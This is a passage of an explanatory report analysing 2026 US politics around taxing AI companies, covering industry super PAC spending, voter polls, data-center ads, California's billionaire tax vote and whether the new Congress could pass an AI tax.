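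In October, Leading the Future launched Building the Future, a super PAC to back candidates who support data centers. This was the closest it came to joining the fight over data center taxes. The new group spent $2.51 million, all on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026).

### Whether industry money defeated the tax

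The evidence does not show that AI companies' spending defeated the token tax. The tax's best-known advocate in New York received more help than opposition from AI groups, and Leading the Future spent almost nothing against McMorrow. Steyer put more than three times as much of his own money into his campaign as the two networks together spent on candidates, but he lost.

It is harder to dismiss the subtler claim that political spending can deter candidates from proposing a tax even if no ads mention taxes. In a New York Times interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar argued that AI billionaires were trying to make Democrats "afraid to take them on". A candidate who saw Think Big spend $8 million over a law that mainly requires safety reports might well expect stronger opposition for proposing a tax on every sale.

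Some Democrats were not deterred. Abdul El-Sayed released his plan for public control of AI companies within about a week of Bores's defeat and told The New Republic that he was "just not afraid" of the super PACs. He won his primary. Casar, Salinas and Kelly introduced their tax bills after Bores lost.

Kelly, however, was not on the ballot in 2026, and an incumbent in a safe seat has little to fear from a super PAC in November. The threat of super PAC spending would matter most to candidates in close races. Some of them may have avoided the subject out of fear, while others may have thought the tax was a bad idea or that voters cared more about electricity bills. Spending records don't show which reason a candidate had.

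## Do voters support taxing AI?

Most voters seem to have supported taxing AI companies in 2026, at least when a pollster described the tax briefly and named something useful to spend the money on. Three polls found majority support, but pollsters who work for Democrats or progressive groups ran all three. No neutral pollster appears to have asked about a token tax or a compute tax by name.

Ramzanali cites two of the three polls. In the first, which Project 270 published in October, 64% of registered voters surveyed in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big tech companies. Impact Research, a Democratic polling firm, conducted the poll with its partners.

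Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned the second poll, which came out in June. According to The New Republic, the pollsters contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters and oversampled swing districts. They defined "working-class" by income, education, type of work, homeownership and savings. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and putting the money into an unemployment fund.

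The third came from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which in July asked voters about a tax on AI companies with four different uses for the money. The only tax question without a political sponsor is in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a survey that the polling company Verasight paid for itself.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Tax in the question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
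| Project 270 | October | Registered voters in battleground states | New taxes on AI and big tech companies | 64% |
| Working Families Power | June | 2,511 working-class registered voters | Tax on large companies that replace workers with AI | 69% |
| Data for Progress | July | Voters | Tax on AI companies, with four possible uses | 59–74% |
| Verasight | June 3–8 | 1,000 adults | Tax on AI companies and data centers to pay a dividend | 39.9% chose it from a list |

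### A tax on layoffs and a tax on use

The Working Families Power question describes a different tax from the ones in most of the bills. It resembles Mallory McMorrow's levy on companies that "automate away jobs", not her token tax. A voter could easily want to penalize layoffs without wanting to tax every firm that uses AI, so the 69% is weak evidence of support for a token tax.

Project 270's question is also broad because it covers new taxes on "AI and big tech companies", so someone who only wants Amazon to pay more corporate income tax could say yes without having any opinion about AI.

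Voters also liked the tax less than the things it might pay for. In the Working Families Power poll, 84% supported free training for workers who lose their jobs to AI and 79% supported making companies share the gains with their staff. Common Dreams reports that the tax was the least popular policy in the poll. The New Republic lists it among policies with support of "80 percent and more", which overstates its support by at least 11 points.

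Support for a tax on AI companies depends on how the money would be spent. Data for Progress found 74% support if it went to job training or a job creation program, 70% for expanded unemployment insurance and 59% for a universal basic income. AI companies would pay in each case, so the 15-point gap between jobs programs and basic income suggests that Greg Casar made a good political choice when he attached his token tax to a jobs program.

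Verasight found a different order of preference. It showed people seven ideas and asked them to check every one they would want policymakers to adopt. The most popular was to tax AI companies and data centers and "redistribute those tax revenues using an AI dividend payment to all Americans", at 39.9%. Free retraining was next at 37.3%, followed by easier access to unemployment benefits at 36.3% and an end to data centers' tax breaks at 35.9%. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the order of these four could be due to chance. A dividend may also sound more modest than a basic income, since it could be only $50 a year.

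The 39.9% figure is probably a better guide to active demand than 64% or 69%, because people had to pick the tax from a list instead of agreeing to it. It does not mean that most people opposed the tax, since those who left the box blank may have opposed it, been indifferent or preferred something else on the list. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing, while 17.7% wanted to ban the use of AI.

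Some pollsters worded their questions in ways that made agreement very likely. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), an online survey of 1,016 registered voters from December 17 to 19, 2025, first told respondents that data centers raise home energy bills, pollute, and use billions in taxpayer funding without creating many jobs. It then asked about a law that "forces Big Tech, not taxpayers, to pay" the data centers' true cost, which made opposing the law sound like agreeing to pay Big Tech's bills. An opponent of the tax could write an equally slanted question about a levy that makes software more expensive for small businesses and helps China catch up.

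Support also seems to depend little on how much the companies would lose. In another survey, 69% favored making AI companies give half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The Working Families Power tax had the same level of support, although the stock transfer would cost the owners of a company like OpenAI far more. Respondents were probably endorsing the principle that AI companies should share their wealth. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) describes the result similarly.

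### Support after an opposing argument

The largest survey on the subject is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), which the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) released in August. CSAIP develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, and in June it published *Taxing AI Isn't Radical*, an essay Ramzanali cites alongside the polls. The survey, conducted with Blue Rose Research, tested 79 economic policies to find out whether people would still support a policy after reading criticism of it. Respondents read a very short argument for each policy and another against it, then had to choose a side.

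After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents, and 48 were ahead by at least 15 points. The lack of an "undecided" option makes the support look firmer than it is. If 45% of people favor a policy, 30% oppose it and 25% have no opinion, and the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the result is 57.5% support and a 15-point lead, even though a quarter of respondents were guessing.

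Policies on taxes, income support and public ownership had significantly less support after the arguments than policies on jobs and training. CSAIP also reports that 31 of the 48 policies that mention AI had majority support. If that count uses the same measure as the overall count of 61, then 30 of the 31 policies that don't mention AI also had a majority, and policies that mention AI were less likely to have one. One likely reason is unfamiliarity, since most people know what unemployment insurance is but few have heard of AI tokens.

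ITIF, which opposes compute taxes, had attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey as a Democratic messaging exercise. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) points out that the survey's last slide identifies which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". This is a fair reason to distrust the choice of questions, but it does not show that the answers were wrong. CSAIP's survey included opposing arguments, which addresses part of the objection.

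One sentence of criticism is still a weaker test of support than months of attack ads. None of the published tax questions mentions that AI companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, which is the argument an opponent would surely use first. That argument might have badly hurt support for a token tax in a year when voters were angry about prices, or it might have done little damage if people assumed that businesses would pay most of the cost.

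### Fear for jobs

Polls by neutral organizations also found widespread worry about jobs. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 registered voters from June 1 to 4 for The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), and found that about 36% were very concerned about AI replacing them at work and another 34% were somewhat concerned.

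In the Working Families Power poll, more people were concerned about job losses in the United States (73%) than about their own job or income, or the jobs of people close to them (62%).

These fears do not amount to hostility toward AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 69% of workers in a Milken Institute and Harris poll believed AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. The word "can" makes this statement easy to agree with, and some who agreed may expect the opportunities to go to other people.

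In an August poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, according to Semafor. But the forecast Wenger cites puts the heaviest job losses in well-paid professions. If the forecast is right, many of the most optimistic workers are also the most likely to lose work, and opinion about a tax could change quickly once they do.

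Voters who fear for their jobs may want training, a slower rollout or stricter rules without ever thinking of a tax. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Xavier Becerra's plan to monitor employment and decide later would arguably satisfy them.

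### Opposition to data centers

Pollsters asked about data centers far more often than about taxes, and opposition to data centers grew during the year. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of February and March, 49% of 1,330 people opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% took neither side. Opposition was 57% among Democrats, 54% among independents and 38% among Republicans, 28% of whom were in favor. In the center's survey of 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, opposition was 61% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

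Views of AI itself did not change over those months. The share expecting it to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%, and 68% still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. So the backlash was against data centers, with no sign that it led to a broader demand to restrain or tax AI companies.

Wording matters here as well. In a May Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, and 48% of all respondents strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). A month later, a Milltown poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that only 34% opposed one near their home and 38% supported it. A neutral option would explain some of the lower opposition but not the higher support. Opinions may also not be firmly held. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers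 in their area* reports that few people claimed to know a lot about the subject, and in Milltown's poll only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

Actual votes were more lopsided than the polls. Americans voted on 47 local and state ballot measures about data centers in 2026, most of them to restrict construction, and supporters of a data center won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Weidinger, 2026, *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*). Places where people were already upset were presumably more likely to hold a vote.

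A tax is a poor fit for voters who don't want a data center built at all. In July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found that most voters did not want a data center as a neighbor but did not want Congress to get involved either. This suggests they might resist the federal taxes proposed by Andrea Salinas and Ron Wyden, although respondents may have been thinking of a ban rather than a tax.

The closest these polls come to showing support for a data center tax is the 35.9% of Verasight's respondents who wanted to end the tax breaks. In a Blue Rose survey published by the environmental group Climate Power (2026), only 16% believed the industry's main financial argument, that tax revenue from data centers lowers local residents' tax bills. Donald Trump made this argument too, but only 18% of his 2024 voters agreed, compared with 14% of Kamala Harris's.

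Party differences on the AI taxes are harder to establish. A spokesperson for Working Families Power told The New Republic that voters did not see its proposals as partisan, but the published accounts give no breakdown by party for the tax. In the Annenberg figures, the national total looks like consensus despite a 19-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the same could be true of the AI taxes.

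### How much the issue weighs on a vote

AI's salience, or how much the issue weighs on people's votes, was low at the start of the year. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, although it had risen faster than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* made the same research sound more dramatic by noting that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

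In summer 2026, most likely voters still named older issues as their top concern. Emerson College Polling surveyed 1,100 likely voters on July 19 and 20 (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). Threats to democracy were the top issue for 28%, the economy for 27%, immigration for 16% and health care for 13%. The remaining 16% covers all other answers, including AI. Most voters also told Pew Research Center (2026) in July that Trump was a factor in their choice.

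Data centers looked much more important in a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported on Election Day, November 3, in which 42% called limiting them very important or their top issue. The figure is not comparable with Emerson's, because asking voters to name their single most important issue produces smaller numbers than letting them rate several as very important. Even so, 42% is high for a subject that hardly figured in national politics two years earlier.

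No pollster appears to have published a similar figure for taxing AI. It would probably have been much lower, since people can see a data center or a higher electricity bill, but most would not see a token tax. Campaign ad spending is a better guide to how much an issue matters to voters than any pollster's list of issues.

A candidate can lose votes by proposing a tax that most voters support. In Project 270's poll, 64% supported a token tax. Suppose everyone else opposed it, so that of 1,000 voters, 640 were for it and 360 against. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the tax, and 5% of the opponents would because they own technology shares or run a business that depends on AI, a candidate who proposes it gains about 13 votes and loses 18.

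## How much did AI taxes feature in the fall campaign?

As far as published counts of ads and positions show, new taxes on AI were almost absent from the fall campaign. Candidates talked far more about data centers. Most of the Democrats who won competitive races for Congress attacked tax breaks for data centers, but ending a tax break is a smaller step than taxing tokens or computing. The main exception was Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, who wanted the public to own part of the AI companies.

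### What the counts measured

Nobody appears to have counted ads about AI taxes, but several organizations have made related counts. The broadest, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), found 136 races for Congress or governor with paid messages on what the group calls "tech accountability": 100 for the House, 19 for governor and 17 for the Senate. The group searched the closed captions of television and radio ads from July 1 to October 30, and Meta's and Google's public ad libraries. Democrats ran such ads in 125 races and Republicans in 28, so both parties did in about 17.

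The search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but nothing about taxes, tokens or computing power. The search would therefore count an ad about protecting children on social media, but would count an ad for a token tax only if it also used one of the listed phrases. The group says spending on ads that mentioned tech accountability and AI was $60 million "by some estimates", so the figure is not its own tally. The two AI super PAC networks spent roughly the same amount on congressional candidates.

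Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reports a narrower count by the Absecon Group, a political strategy firm. By late September, 717 campaigns, from Senate to city council races, had run ads on Meta's and Google's platforms that mentioned data centers. Absecon found that 636 of these campaigns criticized data centers or called for more regulation, and only 10 defended them. The article's party breakdown (342 Democrats, 236 Republicans and 58 others) adds up to 636, so it presumably describes the critics and not all 717 campaigns. If so, more than a third of the critics were Republicans.

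These 717 campaigns spent only $3.26 million on the ads, so the subject looks smaller when measured by spending than by number of campaigns. Most spent less than $500. Five accounted for 43% of the total, and the rest averaged about $2,600.

AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) counts $7.6 million in broadcast television spending on data center ads by late August. The company tracks political advertising and assigns each ad up to three issues. Data centers ranked 43rd of 78 issues, between foreign policy and fundraising. They probably ranked higher by November, because campaigns and other groups released 55 new ads on the subject in July and August, compared with 42 in the first half of the year.

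The Progressive Change Institute's *How Dems Ran 2026* lists the positions that 62 Democrats who won competitive races, 13 for the Senate and 49 for the House, took in debates, speeches, interviews, ads and social media posts, and on their websites. It does not cover spending.

| Count | What it covers | Period | Main result | New AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight | Ads in races for Congress and governor | July 1 – October 30 | 136 races | Not among the search terms |
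| Absecon Group | Meta and Google ads at every level | 2026 to late September | 717 campaigns, $3.26 million | No figure reported |
| AdImpact | Broadcast ads on data centers | January to late August | $7.6 million | No figure reported |
| Progressive Change Institute | Positions of 62 Democratic winners | 2026 campaign | 60 on data center limits or oversight, 48 on tax breaks | No figure in its main findings |

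Tech Oversight and the Progressive Change Institute are advocacy groups that want Democrats to take on large companies, and both benefit if doing so looks like a winning strategy. Tech Oversight openly urges the party to "step on the gas". It also overstates its count, writing that more than 130 Democratic campaigns settled on the message when its figures show 125.

The group argues that its count must be too low because its tools miss streaming television and some stations. That is a fair point about the number of races. But a single cheap ad puts a race on the list, and campaigns don't poll and test every $500 ad as carefully as the group suggests.

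The Progressive Change Institute says in its headline finding that 60 winners called for "new limits" on data centers, but in its section on the issue it says the same 60 supported "stronger oversight". A candidate who wants a data center to disclose its water use supports oversight but has not asked for a limit. The Institute also leaves out Democrats who lost. If nearly all of them held the same position, that position may not have helped the winners.

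On taxes, however, the two groups' bias makes their findings more informative. Either group would have had good reason to publicize a long list of candidates who promised to tax AI companies, but neither includes one in its main findings. This is indirect evidence that few candidates made the promise, though some may have.

### Forty-eight winners against tax breaks

By the Institute's count, 48 of the 62 winners (ten in the Senate and 38 in the House) attacked tax breaks and handouts for Big Tech and data centers. It is unclear how many of the 62 wanted a new tax on AI, tokens, computing or data centers. The Institute may have put that position under its separate heading for taxes on billionaires, the wealthy and corporations. But in the statements it quotes on tax breaks, none of the ten Senate winners asks for a new tax on AI. Scott Colom of Mississippi came closest when he said of Jeff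 Bezos, Elon Musk and others, "They need to pay their share," which could refer to almost any tax.

Some of the winners were specific about what they wanted to end:

- Christina Bohannan, in Iowa's 1st House district, said data centers "should not receive federal tax breaks or other incentives".
- Peggy Flanagan, in Minnesota's Senate race, promised to end the tax incentives for AI and data centers in the 2025 tax law.
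- Annie Andrews, in South Carolina's Senate race, wanted to "end special tax breaks for data centers", along with those for private equity firms, hedge funds and companies that move jobs abroad.
- Jon Ossoff, in Georgia's Senate race, asked his opponent, Mike Collins, during a debate to commit to repealing the law's help for data center developers.

Mark Warner's bill to end bonus depreciation for AI data centers would do much of this without taxing AI itself.

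Other statements are weaker than the Institute's label for them. Ben McAdams of Utah demanded that public subsidies "come with accountability", which would allow the subsidies to continue. Bobby Pulido of Texas asked, "Do they need tax abatements?" Adam Hamilton, who ran for the Senate in Kansas, attacked Senator Roger Marshall for helping to pass a $30 billion tax cut for data centers, but he does not promise to repeal it in the quoted ad. Marshall himself had criticized such tax breaks in July. So not all 48 can be counted as support for repeal.

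Candidates also gave very different figures for the value of the tax breaks. Flanagan and Ossoff valued the breaks in the 2025 law at $70 billion, Cait Conley of New York at $80 billion and Denise Powell of Nebraska at $9 billion. The candidates did not explain their figures in the quoted statements, but bonus depreciation could produce this kind of gap because it mostly delays tax rather than eliminating it. For the 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example, the first-year tax saving is about seven times the value of the delay, and a campaign could cite either number in an ad.

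Attacking an existing tax break was probably more useful to Democrats than promising a new tax. The 2025 law gave them a recorded vote to use against Republican incumbents, and they could contrast the money for data centers with the law's cuts to Medicaid. Proposing a token tax would have given them no such vote and would have let Republicans warn about higher prices.

Republicans used the same attack where they could. In Wisconsin's race for governor, an ad by Republican Tom Tiffany said "Data center David Crowley won't roll back data center tax incentives", according to AdImpact. Crowley, the Democrat, had run an ad that called to "make them pay" as the words "Big Tech" appeared on the screen. Tech Oversight presents Crowley's ad as an example of blaming the industry for the cost of living, though the slogan might also suggest a tax.

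### Electricity bills in Ohio and South Carolina

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to return to the Senate from Ohio, spent the most on data center ads. By late August he had spent $2.4 million on broadcast ads, nearly a third of the national total, and he led digital spending with $437,238. Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, the "Face of Data Centers". In a campaign email, he complained that Husted had given the centers huge tax breaks and said the companies "should pay for their own damn electricity".

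But Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act had a similar aim, so the candidates were closer on electricity than the ads suggested. Brown won, but he and Husted did not differ on whether to tax AI.

In South Carolina, Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline" in ads that linked data centers to living expenses and to Graham's loyalty to Donald Trump. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Graham received $4.5 million in AI money. That money may have given Andrews another argument against Graham, but many South Carolinians would have had other reasons to vote against a Republican that year.

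Newsweek also rates members of Congress by how strongly they favor AI and data centers, and counts 13 "AI boosters" among the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated the day after the election. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans in Congress leaned in favor of data centers on average. A group of defeated Republicans would probably include many boosters even if nobody had voted on the issue. Newsweek also reports that 60% of the defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but it counts only two out of five, or 40%.

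### El-Sayed's campaign for public ownership

El-Sayed came closest of the nominees to running on an AI tax. *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026) reported on June 9 that he wanted the public to own a stake in AI companies, while his primary rivals proposed guardrails. The next day, *Michigan Senate candidate agrees with Sanders on public ownership of AI firms* (Washington Examiner, 2026) said he supported Bernie Sanders's public ownership proposal, which relies on a tax paid in shares.

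Abdul for Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) describes the approach of his own plan as "democratic ownership and governance". That phrase does not commit him to Sanders's tax, since the government could also buy the shares.

El-Sayed kept the idea after winning the nomination. He held a town hall with Michigan State University students in East Lansing in September, and Roth (2026) reports in *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* that he still wanted partial public ownership and would regulate AI companies like public utilities. He may not have worried that the plan would scare off moderate voters, since he was still talking about it by then.

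At least some of his advertising was more conventional and would also have suited a Democrat who did not support public ownership. An online ad from October 15, which the Progressive Change Institute quotes, attacked the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, for owning up to $2.6 million in companies that could profit from data centers. It also accused Rogers of backing nearly $50 billion in tax breaks for AI companies.

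Rogers supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which made him hard to portray as a friend of the AI industry. According to Solis (2026), in *Rogers, El-Sayed outline differing approaches to tariffs and AI*, Rogers and El-Sayed agreed at a Detroit Economic Club forum on October 20 that AI could be dangerous without federal guardrails. They also discussed tariffs at length.

El-Sayed won a race that forecasters had called a tossup two weeks earlier. *Haley Stevens Destroyed Her Political Career for Absolutely Nothing* (Higgins, 2026) emphasizes that El-Sayed overcame months of anti-Muslim attacks, some from his own party. His victory shows that a candidate could support public ownership of AI companies and still win a closely divided state. It is much harder to tell whether the plan gained him any votes, because Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, Mississippi and South Carolina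 that year.

### What the parties' organizations did

The evidence is too thin to establish whether the Democratic National Committee, the party's congressional campaign committees or any state platform took a position on taxing AI. There is more evidence about data centers. *New Dems’ American Promise*, the governing agenda of the center-left House Democrats in the New Democrat Coalition, would "require data centers to pay for their own energy" as one way to lower costs. Like Husted's bill, this proposal is a charge for a service, not a tax.

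In August, the environmental group Climate Power sent a memo urging Democratic campaign committees and possible presidential candidates to focus on the backlash against data centers, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The group argued that falling support for data centers gave Democrats an opening on energy costs and the environment. The memo does not show whether the committees followed this advice.

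Tech Oversight found ads on the subject it studied in 74% of the Republican-held House districts that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee most wanted to win. It also found them in six of the ten Senate races in a program run by the Democrats' Senate committee. Candidates or outside groups may have paid for many of these ads, so the figures do not show the committees' own policies. House Majority PAC, a super PAC that supports House Democrats, ran an ad in Ohio against Representative Mike Turner for backing the 2025 law, which helped speed up data center construction.

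Greg Casar's token tax bill is the strongest link between an AI tax and a party organization, because he chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. But a chair can introduce a bill without the caucus adopting it. Casar had three cosponsors by late August, in a caucus of roughly a hundred members. Their support is evidence of interest in the tax among progressives, but it does not amount to an endorsement by the caucus.

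Similarly, the Working Families Power poll does not establish the Working Families Party's position, since a group may ask voters about a tax while it is still deciding whether to support it. Andrew Yang called for a tax on AI, but his view does not necessarily represent the Forward Party, which he cofounded in 2021 mainly to promote changes to the way Americans vote.

### California's vote on a billionaire tax

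The biggest tax fight of the fall was over California's Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The fight involved many technology fortunes but was not about AI. Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count of November 9, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). The health care workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to replace lost federal health care funding, with a tenth going to education and food assistance.

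A wealth tax depends on what a person owns and where they live. If Larkspur's founder lived in California and had a fortune of $2 billion, she would have owed $100 million regardless of how much the company used its chips. If she lived in Texas, she would have owed nothing, even if every chip and customer was in California. A token tax would instead apply to the company's sales, regardless of her fortune. The wealth tax vote, in which 47.2% voted yes, was therefore not a vote on a compute tax.

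The spending on Proposition 40 is more relevant to AI taxes than the result. Opponents spent $378 million, nearly six times what the two AI super PAC networks spent on congressional candidates. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Google cofounder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to a committee fighting the measure. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, so a donation that large could be a good investment. Owners of AI companies would have less incentive to fight a 3% tax that their customers might end up paying, but a bill that took half their shares could provoke a much more expensive campaign.

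The money does not prove that voters objected to taxing the rich, or even that it decided the result. The same electorate approved a tax on high incomes (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*). Support for Proposition 40 differed by age, with a majority of voters under 30 in favor and about seven in ten of those 65 and older opposed.

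The measure also divided Democrats. Sanders campaigned for it across the state, but Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it because billionaires can move away. "Wealth is movable", he wrote in a June post (quoted in Cooper, 2026, *Newsom calls for a national billionaires’ tax*). He wanted a national minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million and a public fund that would own a major stake in the economy AI creates. His objection would also apply to a state compute tax, but it would be weaker against a tax on tokens sold in California.

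Proposition 42, a rival measure that Newsom endorsed, would ban future wealth taxes in California. It led with 51.6% of the vote on November 9. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reported on November 22 that voters had passed a measure, presumably Proposition 42, that made such a tax much harder to enact. The union had promised to try again in 2028 if the legislature did not find another way to pay for health care. A ban on wealth taxes would presumably still let California tax tokens, as Tom Steyer had proposed, because a token tax applies to sales or usage, not to wealth.

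## Could an AI tax pass the Congress elected in November 2026?

The House could pass an AI tax in 2027 if Democrats agreed on one, and the Senate might too. But President Trump could veto it, and Democrats have too few seats to override him. Their leaders have also promised to deal with other issues first. A federal AI tax is therefore very unlikely before 2029, and the next Democratic presidential nominee's position on it may matter more than any bill written so far.

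Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, giving them full control for the first time since 2023 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era*, 2026). By December 2 they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races undecided (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Their House majority is their largest since 1992 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). They will hold 54 of the 100 Senate seats, presumably counting independents who vote with them, such as Bernie Sanders (OPB, *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs*, 2026).

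### From a bill to a law

The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed lapses. A sponsor would have to reintroduce each of the proposals, Greg Casar's token tax, Mark Kelly's three taxes and Sanders's levy on shares, and recruit cosponsors again. This is a small setback, because sponsors can reuse the text and the bills had few or no cosponsors.

The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. The Ways and Means Committee would normally hold hearings on an AI tax, amend it and vote on it before the full House votes. The bill would then go to the Senate Finance Committee. Senators can write tax bills, as Kelly and Sanders did, but the Senate can pass one only by attaching it to a revenue bill the House has already approved. Both chambers must agree on the same text before sending it to the president.

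An AI tax would be harder to pass in the Senate than in the House because a minority of senators can keep debating a bill indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end the debate. Republicans fell short of that number when they won the Senate in 2024, as GZERO Media's *Republicans regain control of the Senate* noted.

The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats have exactly 259 House seats.

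| Vote | Needed | Democrats have | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, to pass a bill | 218 | 259 | Can lose 41 Democrats |
| Senate, to end debate on an ordinary bill | 60 | 54 | Need 6 Republicans |
| Senate, to pass a budget reconciliation bill | 51 | 54 | Can lose 3 Democrats |
| House, to override a veto | 290 | 259 | Need 31 Republicans |
| Senate, to override a veto | 67 | 54 | Need 13 Republicans |

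Supporters of an AI tax would struggle to win the votes of six Republican senators. Josh Hawley is the only Republican senator known to have spoken at all favorably of the push to tax AI companies. He called it "not bad" but preferred other measures.

### Reconciliation and the veto

Budget reconciliation is the usual way to avoid the 60-vote threshold. Republicans used it to pass the 2025 tax law, so Democrats could use it to end bonus depreciation for data centers.

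The process begins with a budget resolution, a plan that both chambers adopt and the president does not sign. The resolution sets how much committees must change revenue or spending, but lets them choose how. If it required the Finance Committee to raise $30 billion over ten years, the committee could choose a token tax, a data center tax or something unrelated to AI. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it. Democrats would need 51 votes rather than 50, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie, presumably against them.

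Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that does not affect the budget or affects it only incidentally, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A tax on tokens or on a data center's receipts should survive, since its main effect is to raise money. Mark Warner's requirement that data centers report their water use probably would not survive, and neither would the instructions in Sanders's bill for the government's representatives on company boards. The Senate parliamentarian would have to consider whether a transfer of shares counts as revenue at all, which is a harder question.

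The rule also applies to provisions that add to the deficit after the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. Warner's depreciation plan could break it, because the Tax Foundation expects the plan to lose money from 2034 on. Democrats could offset that loss by putting a tax with steadier revenue, such as Andrea Salinas's tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, in the same part of the bill.

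Trump could still veto a reconciliation bill. He has not taken a clear position on a token tax, but he has urged states to cut taxes on data centers, so he would be unlikely to sign a new federal one. Democrats could attach an AI tax to a bill he needs, such as one that funds the government, but that bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, the threshold that reconciliation avoids.

A public stake in AI companies has somewhat better prospects than a tax, since Trump has said he might want such a stake. A bill that only created a fund for shares companies gave voluntarily might attract some members of both parties. It would be far weaker than Sanders's compulsory levy, but several Republican senators were skeptical even of Trump's version.

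### What Neal, Wyden and Schumer have promised

Richard Neal of Massachusetts expects to chair the Ways and Means Committee for a second time (Bramwell, 2026, *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center*). His priorities are extending the Affordable Care Act's tax credits for health insurance and repairing trade with Canada and Mexico (NewsRadio 560 WHYN, 2026, *Neal Discusses Priorities For Next Congressional Term*). He told NBC10 Boston that Democrats "should have a positive agenda" and should not lead with impeaching Trump (*With Democrats retaking House and Senate, Mass. lawmakers eye leadership roles*). He does not appear to have said anything about taxing AI since the election.

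Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, is much more committed to the idea and released his own data center tax bill in October. But in news reports after the election, he talked about other things. *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress* (Elmer, 2026) describes the agenda he released on November 4, which focused on affordability and on oversight of corporations and special interests. Five days later he told Oregon reporters that Democrats would move "immediately" to restore health insurance subsidies and lift a new work requirement for Medicaid. He also wanted to stop Trump's tariffs.

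His silence on data centers probably means that other business comes first, not that he has changed his mind. As chairman he can schedule hearings on his own bill, which he could not do in the minority. A hearing would push the industry to say publicly what taxes it could accept, which OpenAI and Anthropic avoided doing before the election.

The health care plans could create an opening for an AI tax because they are expensive and Wyden has not said how Democrats would pay for them. In 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that extending the insurance subsidies for ten years would cost $350 billion, according to OPB. The AI taxes with published estimates would cover only a small share of that. Salinas's electricity tax would raise about $17.6 billion over ten years, or 5% of the cost, and Warner's plan would raise about $30 billion, or 9%. Casar's 3% tax would cover the full cost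 only if AI sales totaled $11.7 trillion over the decade. The sponsors have also promised the revenue to other programs. Wyden instead suggested raising the effective tax rate on the very rich.

Chuck Schumer, the incoming Senate majority leader, set out the Democrats' plans on December 7. His first bills will deal with lawmakers' stock trading, health care and tariffs (PBS News, *Schumer says Democrats will launch new majority with bills on stock trading*, 2026). He also wants to raise the minimum wage within the first 100 days (Rainey, *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*, 2026). AI regulation is first among the more complicated subjects planned for later in 2027.

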